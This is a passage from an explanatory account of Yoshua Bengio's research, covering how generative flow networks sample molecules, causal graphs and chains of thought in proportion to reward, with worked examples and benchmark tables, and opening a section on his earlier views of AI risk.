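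But an expert can specialize in a subject without learning a separate causal mechanism. An expert on health might contain everything the model knows about pneumonia, fever and drugs without separating their causes from their effects. A more relevant test is whether developers can update one part of the model without disturbing the rest. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried this by retraining a group of 32 experts separately and putting it back into the full 128-expert model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the retrained group did on its own.

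### Modules in Scientist AI

Scientist AI loosely resembles RIMs in having separate components, but its Explainer and Predictor divide the work by function rather than by causal mechanism. Its designers assign each component's role, whereas roles in RIMs emerged from competition.

The idea of separate causal mechanisms is preserved more clearly in the explanations than in the network that produces them. "Pneumonia causes crackles" and "pneumonia causes fever" are separate statements, and the Explainer can revise one without the other even if the same neurons produce both.

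## Why did the search for new molecules lead to generative flow networks?

Bengio's group developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to search for drugs, and later used them to generate causal graphs. A drug designer wants small molecules that bind tightly to a particular protein, but can test only a tiny share of the candidates in animals or people. Designers therefore use cheaper tests as proxies for expensive ones: experiments on cells for clinical trials, simulations of binding for experiments on cells, and a neural network's predictions for the simulations. Each proxy can rank molecules wrongly.

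*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GFlowNet to address this problem. Emmanuel and his father, Yoshua Bengio, contributed the original idea, and Yoshua wrote the proofs of the main results. In a blog post, *Generative Flow Networks*, Yoshua wrote that further work on GFlowNets aimed to bring system-2 inductive biases into neural networks, which links GFlowNets to his earlier programme.

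### A batch of promising and varied candidates

A laboratory can test many molecules at once, but each round takes time and money, so a project may get only a few rounds. The 2021 paper planned for this with active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from next:

1. Train a proxy to predict scores, using the molecules that the expensive test has already measured.
2. Train a generator to build molecules that the proxy scores highly.
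3. Draw a batch of molecules from the generator.
4. Run the expensive test on the batch, add the results to the data and start again.

The batch should be varied as well as promising. Suppose ten molecules each have a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if they are different enough to succeed or fail independently, but only 20% if they are near-copies that succeed or fail together. Variety also improves the proxy, because testing a batch from one small region corrects the proxy's mistakes only in that region.

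Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to producing such a batch. It trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next step, to maximize the expected reward. If one molecule has a predicted score of 8.4 and a thousand others have 8.3, the best policy builds the first molecule every time, even though the difference could easily be an error in the proxy. Designers could instead generate many candidates and choose a varied set by comparing them in pairs, but 100,000 candidates would require about five billion comparisons.

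Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues set a different goal, which was to build each molecule x with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / Z

The goal is to sample each molecule with probability equal to its reward divided by Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible molecules. A molecule with twice the reward then appears twice as often, and the others keep some chance of appearing. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample this way in principle, but it can get stuck near one group of good molecules. A GFlowNet learns how to sample during training, so afterwards it builds each molecule in one short series of steps.

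### Six ways to build the same molecule

The generator starts with nothing and adds one building block at a time. The possible partial molecules form a directed graph, with an arrow for each permitted addition. Different routes through the graph can lead to the same molecule. For example, adding a chlorine atom to a core and then adding a ring gives the same result as adding the ring first.

Earlier methods handle these meeting points badly. Suppose molecule A is a chain that the permitted steps can build in only one order, and molecule B is a core with three different side groups, which the generator can attach in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Both have a reward of 1, so each should have a probability of 1/2. A 2019 method by Lars Buesing and colleagues treats every order as a separate result, so it samples A with probability 1/7 and B with probability 6/7.

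The 2021 paper proved that, in general, the older method samples x in proportion to n(x) × R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders that lead to x. This bias grows quickly with molecule size. Seven different side groups can be added to a core in 5,040 orders, so the method would sample large molecules far more often than small ones with the same reward.

A GFlowNet avoids this by treating probability like water in a network of pipes. Water enters at the empty molecule, divides at each partial molecule and leaves at the finished ones. The amount that leaves at x must equal R(x), and none may disappear on the way. Writing F for flow, every state s after the start must satisfy the flow consistency equation:

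Σ F(parent → s) = R(s) + Σ F(s → child)

The sums run over the states that lead directly to s and the states that s leads directly to. R(s) is zero for an unfinished molecule.

In the example, two units of water enter. One goes to A and the other to the core of B. From the core, 1/3 of a unit flows to each of the three partial molecules with one side group, and each of those splits its share into two flows of 1/6. Each partial molecule with two side groups has two parents, so it receives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Together, these three deliver one unit to B. All six routes share that unit, whereas the older method in effect gave each route its own unit.

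To build a molecule, the generator follows the water at random. It chooses each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow leaving the current state. The proof that this gives R(x) / Z moves forward one step at a time. The generator is certain to visit the starting state, which carries the whole flow Z. Suppose it reaches each parent s of some state s′ with probability F(s) / Z. The probability that it reaches s′ is then:

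Σ [F(s) / Z] × [F(s → s′) / F(s)] = Σ F(s → s′) / Z = F(s′) / Z

F(s) cancels, and the flows into s′ add up to F(s′). The same step applies at every state up to the finished molecules, where the flow equals the reward.

### Learning the flows

The drug experiments involved up to 10^16 states, far too many for a list of flows. A neural network therefore estimates them, and training reduces the mismatch at the states it visits:

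loss = [log(ε + flow in) − log(ε + R + flow out)]²

The loss uses logarithms because flows near the start are far larger than flows near the end. Suppose the network estimates one flow as 1,010,000 when it should be 1,000,000, and another as 2 when it should be 1. Without logarithms, the squared errors would be 100 million and 1, so the network would hardly learn the second flow, even though that estimate is off by a factor of two. With logarithms, the squared errors are about 0.0001 and 0.48. The small constant ε prevents the logarithm of a nearly zero flow from dominating the loss.

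Training can use routes from any policy that gives every relevant route some chance. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues made the generator take a random step 5% of the time so that it kept exploring. They proved that a network with zero loss on all the routes samples exactly in proportion to the reward, but no practical training run reaches zero loss on every route through a space of 10^16 states.

### The first tests

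The researchers began with a four-dimensional grid of 4,096 cells. The program starts in one corner and can only increase a coordinate or stop. High rewards lie in 16 separate places, with very low rewards between them. Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the program's results.

The GFlowNet came close to those probabilities and found all 16 peaks. Markov chain Monte Carlo needed exponentially more samples to reach the same accuracy, and took much longer to find the peaks when the researchers lowered the rewards between them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also found every peak, but much more slowly than the GFlowNet and only with an unusually large bonus for random behaviour. Another, soft actor-critic, found at most 10.

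The drug task targeted soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in respiratory and heart disease. The generator built each molecule from up to eight blocks, chosen from a library of 72. Its reward came from a proxy trained on 300,000 molecules whose simulated binding scores mostly fell between 0 and 10. To make the generator more selective, the researchers raised the score to a power. At the tenth power, a molecule that scores 8 is 3.8 times as likely to appear as one that scores 7.

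| Method | Average score, best 10 | Best 100 | Best 1,000 | Similarity among the best 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.34 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 8.03 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 8.08 | 7.82 | 0.62 |
| JT-VAE with Bayesian optimization | 6.03 | 5.86 | 5.31 | not reported |

MARS is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method for molecules, and JT-VAE is a variational autoencoder for them. The first three methods each generated a million molecules, while the fourth generated about a thousand in the same computing time. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random molecules scored 0.23. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons with scores above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100. In the best run, 2,339 molecules scored above 8, and 39 of them were in the proxy's training data.

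The gain in variety is more convincing than the gain in score. The proxy had a mean squared error of 0.6, or a typical error of nearly 0.8 points. This is larger than any gap between the GFlowNet, MARS and PPO in the table, so the GFlowNet might not lead in a more accurate test.

It is also unclear how closely the samples followed the reward. Checking this directly would have meant adding up every route to each molecule, so the researchers instead compared the reward with the network's estimate of the flow into each finished molecule. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 0.58 when it should have been 1, and the correlation was 0.69. The network was giving the best molecules too little probability. This is acceptable in drug design, because the batch is still good and varied, but it would be a more serious fault in a system whose purpose is to report probabilities.

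The generator was trained on a million molecules out of some 10^16 possibilities, so it had to generalize. Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) explained in *GFlowNet Foundations* that this can work if good molecules share patterns, because the network can use those patterns to find others. If good molecules are scattered at random, a GFlowNet should do no better than Markov chain Monte Carlo. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derived a guarantee of accuracy that requires more training samples as the number of states and the length of the routes increase. Nobody could collect enough samples for 10^16 states, so in practice the network has to rely on shared patterns.

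### Results over several rounds

The researchers then tested the whole active-learning loop, using the binding simulation in place of laboratory experiments. The simulation took about 30 seconds of processor time per molecule, according to an online summary of the paper by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues. Each method began with 2,000 scored molecules and added 200 per round. After 1,800 simulations, the GFlowNet's ten best molecules had an average score of 8.83 and its hundred best 7.76, compared with 8.27 and 7.08 for MARS. Similarity fell from 0.60 in the starting set to 0.54 with the GFlowNet but rose to 0.64 with MARS. PPO's training was too unstable to give a result.

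The starting data on the grid covered only 4 of the 16 peaks. The GFlowNet found 10 within five rounds, and Markov chain Monte Carlo took ten rounds to find as many. PPO had found 8 by the end.

Variety protects against scattered errors in a proxy, but not against a proxy that gives its highest scores to a whole class of useless molecules. In one informal experiment, the researchers rewarded molecules for log P, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. The GFlowNet quickly produced molecules with values above 20, whereas ibuprofen's is between 3.5 and 4. The researchers called values that high "biologically uninteresting".

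### Detailed balance and trajectory balance

The original loss has to add up the flows from every parent of every state it visits, which is slow for molecules with many possible parents. *GFlowNet Foundations* replaced those sums with a condition on a single arrow, called detailed balance after a similar condition in Markov chain Monte Carlo:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each next step. The backward policy, P_B, gives the probability that the step into s′ came from s. In the example, a partial molecule with two side groups has two possible parents, so P_B might give each of them 1/2. Designers can choose the backward policy freely or let the network learn it. For any given backward policy, only one set of flows matches the rewards.

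Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, found that both of these losses learn slowly when routes are long. When the generator discovers an unusually good molecule, the loss at first corrects only the flow into that molecule. The correction moves back another step only when training visits the previous state again. Trajectory balance compares the two policies over a complete route of n steps:

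Z × P_F(step 1) × … × P_F(step n) = R(x) × P_B(step 1) × … × P_B(step n)

For one of the six routes to B, the left side multiplies Z, which is 2, by the probabilities of the generator's choices. These are 1/2 for the core of B and 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the three side groups, so the left side is 2 × 1/12 = 1/6. The right side starts with the reward, which is 1. Any of the three groups could have been added last, which contributes 1/3, and either of the other two could have been added before it, which contributes 1/2, so the right side is 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the network had any of these probabilities wrong, the two sides would usually differ, and a single update would adjust every step on the route.

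On the drug task, sampling probabilities correlated significantly better with reward under trajectory balance than under either earlier loss. Training was also up to five times faster than with the original loss, because it no longer had to list parents. Whitammer and colleagues then generated peptides, short strings of amino acids, and used a classifier's estimate of how likely each was to kill microbes as the reward. The best hundred peptides had an average reward of 0.85 with trajectory balance and 0.78 with the earlier losses. They differed from one another by an average of 18.4 edits, compared with 12.6 for the earlier losses. Soft actor-critic reached a reward of 0.80, but its peptides differed by only 8.4 edits. But trajectory balance makes training noisier, because each update depends on a whole random route.

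### How different is this from reinforcement learning?

The peptide generator adds amino acids from left to right, so each peptide can be built in only one way. Whitammer and colleagues pointed out that in this case both earlier GFlowNet losses are equivalent to soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

Soft Q-learning is a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable as well as for reaching good outcomes. If the reward for building x is log R(x) and the bonus for unpredictability has a weight of 1, the best policy takes each route to x with a probability proportional to R(x). This samples objects in proportion to R(x) when each has only one route, but when an object can have several, the bias towards objects with many routes returns. *GFlowNet Foundations* had therefore concluded that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized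 reinforcement learning were equivalent only in the one-route case.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) refuted this in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* by adding log P_B to the reward for each step, which acts as a penalty wherever routes meet. In the example, the penalties on any route to B add up to log(1/3) + log(1/2) = log(1/6). Each of the six routes now has a weight of 1/6 instead of 1, so B has a total weight of 1, the same as A. The best policy for this corrected problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy.

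Their analysis also explains why the reinforcement learning algorithms did badly in 2021. They had no step penalties, and their bonus for unpredictability was generally too small. On the drug task, the bonus had a weight of one millionth, so PPO was almost purely maximizing the score, and no amount of training would have given it the right distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues applied the correction to an algorithm called Munchausen DQN. On the drug task, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than GFlowNets trained with detailed balance, trajectory balance or subtrajectory balance, and its probabilities matched the rewards better than those of the first two. On the grid, it learned faster than all three when every method used the same fixed backward policy, but subtrajectory balance did better in some cases when it could learn its own.

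Yoshua Bengio accepted the connection and helped extend it. He co-authored *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), which described the two approaches as "one and the same, up to a correction of the reward function". The paper proved that trajectory balance with a fixed backward policy is the same as path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, apart from a constant factor. It also reported experiments on six sets of evolutionary trees, which measured the correlation between the trees' scores and the logarithms of their sampling probabilities. The correlations for the two algorithms never differed by more than 0.04.

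The GFlowNet's training method was less new than it first appeared. Its inventors' more original contribution was to identify the bias from multiple routes and develop the flows and backward policies that remove it. Path consistency learning with uncorrected rewards would still choose B six times out of seven. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also notes that the equivalence covers only entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning has a different goal. Even so, Scientist AI has one of its roots in reinforcement learning, whose use on language models Bengio later criticised.

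### Molecular design in 2025 and 2026

GFlowNets soon spread beyond Bengio's group. According to Mila's *GFlowNets*, about 100 researchers attended the first GFlowNet workshop in November 2023, and half came from fields such as biology, physics and chemistry.

Much of the research on improving training still relies on the drug task from 2021. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses the same building blocks and limit of eight per molecule. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) counts the high-scoring groups of molecules its method finds for the same protein.

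Methods for this task have improved considerably. *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) measured how many states a method must visit before its best hundred molecules average more than 8.0. Trajectory balance needed 12,816 states, and a version that plans ahead needed 5,204. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold improvement in finding varied, high-quality candidates, but it compares against the original 2021 loss, which trajectory balance had already outperformed.

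The 2021 task also did not account for whether a chemist could make the molecules. Some later GFlowNets address this by building molecules only through known types of chemical reaction. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) presents a rival approach that needs more computation. Its generator learns from a program that searches for a way to make each finished molecule.

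GFlowNets have done less well when they can score only a few molecules. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) used a benchmark that allows 10,000 evaluations, a hundredth of the number each main method generated in 2021. The benchmark measures how good a method's ten best molecules are over the course of the search. On a task involving the enzyme GSK3β, a version of REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecular design, scored 0.830, while a GFlowNet with the same reward adjustments scored 0.502. The paper's method, a different GFlowNet called S3-GFN, was competitive with strong rivals when combined with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines good molecules. The benchmark doesn't measure variety, the GFlowNet's main strength, but the results show that sampling in proportion to reward can be a slow way to find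 the few best molecules.

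## How did a molecule sampler become a way to reason over theories?

A GFlowNet can build anything that has steps and a score, so the object does not have to be a molecule. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues considered what happens if the object is a hypothesis and the reward is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data:

R(hypothesis) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

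The reward is the numerator of Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, and Z, the sum of all the rewards, is the denominator. A trained GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward, so with this reward it samples from the posterior. The program has to calculate the reward of only one hypothesis at a time, which is often easy, and never has to list them all.

### Three causal graphs

Suppose the doctor's records show only whether each patient had pneumonia and whether each had a high fever. These two variables allow only three causal graphs without loops. In the invented figures below, the simplest graph, which has no arrow, has the highest prior probability. The two graphs with an arrow fit the records equally well, because records gathered under fixed conditions are not enough to determine the arrow's direction.

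| Graph | Prior | Likelihood (millionths) | Reward (millionths) | Posterior | Posterior after an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 14% | 23% |
| Pneumonia → fever | 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 43% | 70% |
| Fever → pneumonia | 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 43% | 7% |

The sampler starts with no arrows. It stops there with probability 1/7 or adds one of the two possible arrows, each with probability 3/7. After adding an arrow, it has to stop, because a second arrow would create a loop.

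For the last column, the doctor gives some people a drug that prevents fever, and they catch pneumonia as often as before. If that result is ten times less probable when fever causes pneumonia, the third graph's reward falls from 3 to 0.3 relative to the others.

Before the experiment, several graphs tied for best, so a program that reported only one would have had to pick one arbitrarily. Half the time, it would have reported a graph in which preventing fever prevents pneumonia. The posterior gives that claim a probability of 43%, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

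### Summing over everything left unsaid

Many questions concern only part of a hypothesis. A doctor may want the probability of pneumonia whatever else is true of the patient, which means adding up the probabilities of all complete hypotheses that include pneumonia. The flow through the partial hypothesis "pneumonia" usually underestimates this total.

Suppose a hypothesis says which disease the patient has and whether she has ever smoked, and the sampler can settle either question first. The rewards are:

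- pneumonia, has smoked: 3
- pneumonia, never smoked: 1
- bronchitis, has smoked: 2
- bronchitis, never smoked: 4

The rewards for pneumonia add up to 4 out of 10, so its probability is 40%. But if the sampler reaches each hypothesis equally often by either order, only 2 units of flow pass through the state "pneumonia, smoking not yet settled". The other 2 arrive through states where the sampler settled smoking first. Dividing the flow through that one state by the total would therefore give 20%.

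Bengio and colleagues solved this with conditional flows. The network receives the partial hypothesis s as an extra input and learns a new set of flows, as if construction had started at s. Every completion of s must now get its whole reward from that starting point, so the flow that enters there is the sum the doctor wanted:

F(s | s) = Σ R(s′), over all completions s′ of s

P(s) = F(s | s) / Z

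In the example this gives 4 / 10. With three hundred yes-or-no statements, a question about one of them would require a sum of 2^299 terms, but a trained network could estimate that sum in a single pass. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the training, and Bengio and colleagues noted that the estimated probabilities might not add up to exactly 1. Scientist AI's Predictor must similarly give a probability for one statement while leaving most others open.

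The same approach can measure how uncertain the posterior is. A second network with the reward −R log R supplies the extra sum needed to calculate the entropy. For the three causal graphs, the entropy falls from 1.45 bits before the experiment to 1.12 bits after it. In a talk that June, *GFlowNets and System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2022) suggested training another GFlowNet to propose the experiments that would reveal the most about the causal model.

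### Sampling causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) ran the first serious test on causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. Their program, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with a set of variables and no arrows. At each step, a neural network gives the probabilities of stopping and of adding each possible arrow. A mask rules out existing arrows and any that would complete a loop. For example, after A → B and B → C, it blocks C → A.

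A graph with five arrows has 120 possible orders of construction, so it needs the GFlowNet's correction for multiple routes. Graphs also have an advantage over molecules, because every partial graph is already a complete hypothesis with its own reward. Deleu and colleagues could therefore write the training condition without any flows:

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

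Here G′ is the graph G with one more arrow. For the step from no arrow to "pneumonia → fever", the left side is 3 × 1 × 1/7 and the right side is 1 × 3/7 × 1, so both are 3/7. Training depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. Since a new arrow into one variable changes only how well the graph predicts that variable, the program can rescore only that part.

Deleu and colleagues first checked the method on problems small enough to solve exactly. There are 29,281 possible graphs of five variables, and they calculated the reward of every one. They repeated this for 20 randomly generated true graphs, each with 100 data points. The sampler's probabilities for individual arrows, and for longer causal paths, correlated strongly with the exact ones.

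With 20 variables there are about 10^72 possible graphs, too many to enumerate, so the researchers compared the samples with the true graph instead. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with methods based on Markov chain Monte Carlo and on variational inference.

The results on real data were much weaker. The researchers used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with biologists' reference graph, which has 17 arrows. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen arrow in the reference above a randomly chosen arrow absent from it. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541, the best of six rivals scored 0.548, and guessing would score 0.5. DAG-GFlowNet's graphs needed an average of 22.9 changes to match the reference. A graph with no arrows would need only 17, and none of the seven methods beat that. Deleu and colleagues cautioned that the reference may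 be unrealistic or incomplete.

They then used a second dataset that included experiments in which chemicals disturbed the cells. The score rose to 0.700, compared with 0.665 for a Markov chain method and 0.816 for the exact posterior. This fits the earlier argument that interventions reveal causal direction, although the second dataset also had over six times as many measurements and recorded them in a different form.

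The protein data gave better evidence that the sampler keeps rival hypotheses. A variational method called BCD Nets produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples, while DAG-GFlowNet produced many, including sets of graphs that fit the data equally well. Another variational method, DiBS, uses a penalty to discourage loops instead of a mask to prevent them, and 1.5% of its graphs contained a loop.

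Deleu and colleagues found two obstacles to scaling. First, more data makes training harder. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on a few graphs, and a single arrow can change the reward by an enormous factor that the network has to match. Shrinking these differences would make training easier but would also change the posterior. In the three-graph example, halving the logarithms of the rewards turns a posterior of 14%, 43% and 43% into 22%, 39% and 39%. Second, with 50 variables, the method was still competitive but its results varied more, and the researchers suspected that the network was underfitting, that is, failing to match the rewards it was trained on.

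DAG-GFlowNet also samples only the graph's arrows. Its reward averages over the parameters of each mechanism, using a formula that exists for simple cases such as linear relationships. A follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), used one GFlowNet to sample both the graph and the parameters of its mechanisms, and those mechanisms need not be linear.

### The same gradient as variational inference

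Bayesian inference with a neural network was also the purpose of the variational methods that Bengio's group had worked on since 2014. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved that the two approaches partly coincide. The result concerns trajectory balance, the loss that compares the forward and backward policies over a complete route. If the training routes come from the generator's own current policy, then for the generator's parameters:

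average gradient of the loss = 2 × gradient of KL(P_F || P_B)

P_F is the probability of each route under the generator. P_B is its probability if someone drew a finished object in proportion to its reward and then took it apart with the backward policy. This is the reverse direction of the divergence, which the variational bound also uses. The methods then differ only in how noisy their updates are, because a GFlowNet's running estimate of Z cancels some of the randomness. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) later extended the proof to updates of that estimate.

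In the earlier alarm example, the reverse direction alone could lead the generator to settle on the sensor fault and drop the gas leak. A generator that never proposes a leak also never trains on one, so its own samples can't reveal the mistake.

GFlowNets and variational methods differ when the training routes come from another source, such as a more random version of the policy or a store of earlier routes. A GFlowNet can train on these routes directly. If one ended in a leak, the mismatch would be large, and training would push the leak's probability back up. A variational method needs an average under its own policy, so it has to reweight routes from other sources. A route with a probability of 0.1 under its own policy and 0.001 under the exploring policy gets a weight of 100, and a few such routes can dominate the average.

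Whitammer and colleagues measured the difference on causal graphs small enough to check exactly. The errors below are Jensen-Shannon divergences from the true posterior. This measure is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence and is zero when the two distributions match.

| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
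| Variational (reverse KL), own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Trajectory balance, exploring samples | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Variational (reverse KL), exploring samples | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, as the proof predicts. Exploration cut the GFlowNet's error about 500-fold with five variables but made the variational method much worse. The GFlowNet's error with exploration still grew more than a thousandfold between three and five variables, so its accuracy on small graphs is a poor guide to its accuracy on large ones.

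Whitammer and colleagues also tested the forward direction of the KL divergence on a grid with four separate peaks. Training with it found the peaks quickly but modelled their shapes poorly, whereas trajectory balance with exploration found all four and modelled them precisely. This advantage depends on a good exploration policy, and the researchers left open how to choose one.

The paper links GFlowNets to the older line of research. It cites the 1995 wake-sleep algorithm and Bornschein and Bengio's reweighted version, and shows how a variant of wake-sleep arises from the gradients of the GFlowNet loss.

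### A small world model and a large inference machine

Bengio had larger objects in mind than causal graphs of proteins. In his March 2022 essay on GFlowNets, he listed molecules, causal graphs and explanations for a scene among the things they could build, and called thoughts "the real inspiration". *GFlowNet Foundations* had already sketched how a GFlowNet might build such explanations. Given some observed variables, it would assemble the rest of a factor graph from reusable pieces, and Bengio and colleagues described the added part as an explanation for the observations. They suggested a prior that favours pieces with few variables and cited Goyal and Bengio's work on independent mechanisms.

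In a 2022 tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain explicitly separated a system-2 world model, which holds knowledge in separate pieces, from a system-1 inference machine, which learns to give quick answers consistent with that knowledge. They also called GFlowNets a good candidate for implementing the consciousness prior, since each step of reasoning could select just a few elements. Bengio's own writing from the time therefore documents the connection between this 2017 idea and the new method.

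Bengio and Hu gave the fullest version in 2023, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They argued that the world model should be compact, because real data are limited and a needlessly complicated model can fit them without capturing the underlying rules. They also argued that the inference machine should be very large, because inference can be hard even when the rules are simple, as in Go.

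Bengio and Hu considered it an "Achilles' heel" of language models that a single network has to both model the world and do inference. They proposed a separate inference machine. A large network normally needs a lot of data to train, so they proposed generating it. The inference machine would train by querying the world model and checking whether its own answers agreed with it. A question such as how to make fluffy brioche would draw on several pieces of knowledge about baking, and such pieces can be combined into endless new questions. The supply of training examples would then depend on computing power instead of the amount of real data.

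Bengio and Hu also wanted the system to consider many possible world models, and cited work by Deleu and colleagues as a way to infer them from data. Their proposal contained most of the 2025 design for Scientist AI, including the names "world model" and "inference machine", but had a different purpose. They wanted AI that would make fewer factual errors and cope better with new situations. They mentioned that relying on a single world model could lead to confident mistakes and "unsafe decisions", but they meant ordinary unreliability and did not discuss an AI with dangerous goals. They also described causal knowledge as useful for deciding how to achieve one's goals. The next post on Bengio's blog was about slowing down AI development.

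Their argument for a large inference machine addresses overfitting, or memorising examples without learning the general pattern. The 2022 tutorial had called underfitting "the real danger", and Deleu and colleagues suspected underfitting with 50 variables. In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, the abstract of a 2023 workshop talk, Bengio said that the error approaches zero as the network and its training time grow. This claim concerns the limit and gives no estimate of how large a network would have to be for a thousand variables, or for a theory written in ordinary language.

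### Chains of thought as hidden explanations

Bengio and Hu had suggested that a language model's "inner voice" could serve as a latent variable that helps to explain the text around it. Later in 2023, Hu, Jain and colleagues, in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, tested this idea, with Bengio among the authors. Let X be a question, Y its answer and Z a chain of thought between them. The probability of the answer is a sum over every possible chain:

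p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z, Y | X), over all Z

A language model can easily score any complete text made up of a beginning X, a middle Z and an ending Y. But it writes from left to right, so it cannot easily choose a Z that fits a given Y. If a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry, "She ate a mouse" connects the two, but a model that sees only the beginning may write a middle that doesn't fit the ending.

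Hu and colleagues made a copy of a language model and trained it as a GFlowNet. The reward for a chain Z was the probability the original model assigned to the whole text of X, Z and Y, which is proportional to the posterior p(Z | X, Y). In most of the reasoning tasks, the copy was given only the question, so it could later generate chains for questions that came without answers. The copy generates each text in only one order, so the problem of multiple routes does not arise.

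A simple test shows how GFlowNet training differs from ordinary reward maximization. The researchers asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. PPO, which rewarded every valid number equally, taught the model to give valid numbers but left it heavily biased towards some of them. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

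In another task, the model filled in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning (direct training on examples) and 2.4 for prompting alone.

The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time, so it needed to plan the steps. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, all with three or four numbers.

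| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 worked examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found chains that the original model scored highly but that misused the calculator. Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet was less vulnerable to such faults in the reward because it spread its probability over many chains.

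They also asked a model to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. For each sentence, it generated ten reasons, gave an answer based on each and took a majority vote, which is a rough way of averaging over the posterior. The method helped most when labelled data were scarce. With 20 labelled examples it reached 81.1% accuracy, against 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

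The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Hu and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold for larger models but had not tested this. They acknowledged that finding good chains for more complex problems remained difficult.

The method also improves a model's inference without improving its knowledge, as the researchers pointed out. The original language model serves as the world model, which isn't compact and reflects the habits of the people who wrote its training text. If it assigns a high probability to a false claim, even a perfect sampler will find convincing reasons for that claim.

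## What changed Bengio's mind about AI risk in 2023?

Bengio says ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him that human-level AI could be years away instead of decades. He had known the main arguments for concern well before then, and by 2019 he had publicly accepted several of them.

### What he said before ChatGPT

In the January 2016 interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, the journalist Will Knight asked Bengio whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way, and that machines learned slowly from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences, but worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. A forum post about the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, counted him with LeCun and Andrew Ng among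 the researchers who publicly doubted that AI would soon threaten human survival.

He was blunter in an interview with Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings of superintelligent AI, he said, "I'm not concerned about these things." He called the scenarios science fiction and thought they might be drawing attention away from problems such as autonomous weapons and biased data. He acknowledged that things might be different in a few decades. He would not predict when human-level AI would arrive, beyond saying that it would not be in the next few years. Using an image he borrowed from LeCun, he compared researchers to climbers who see the next hills only as they near the top of the first.

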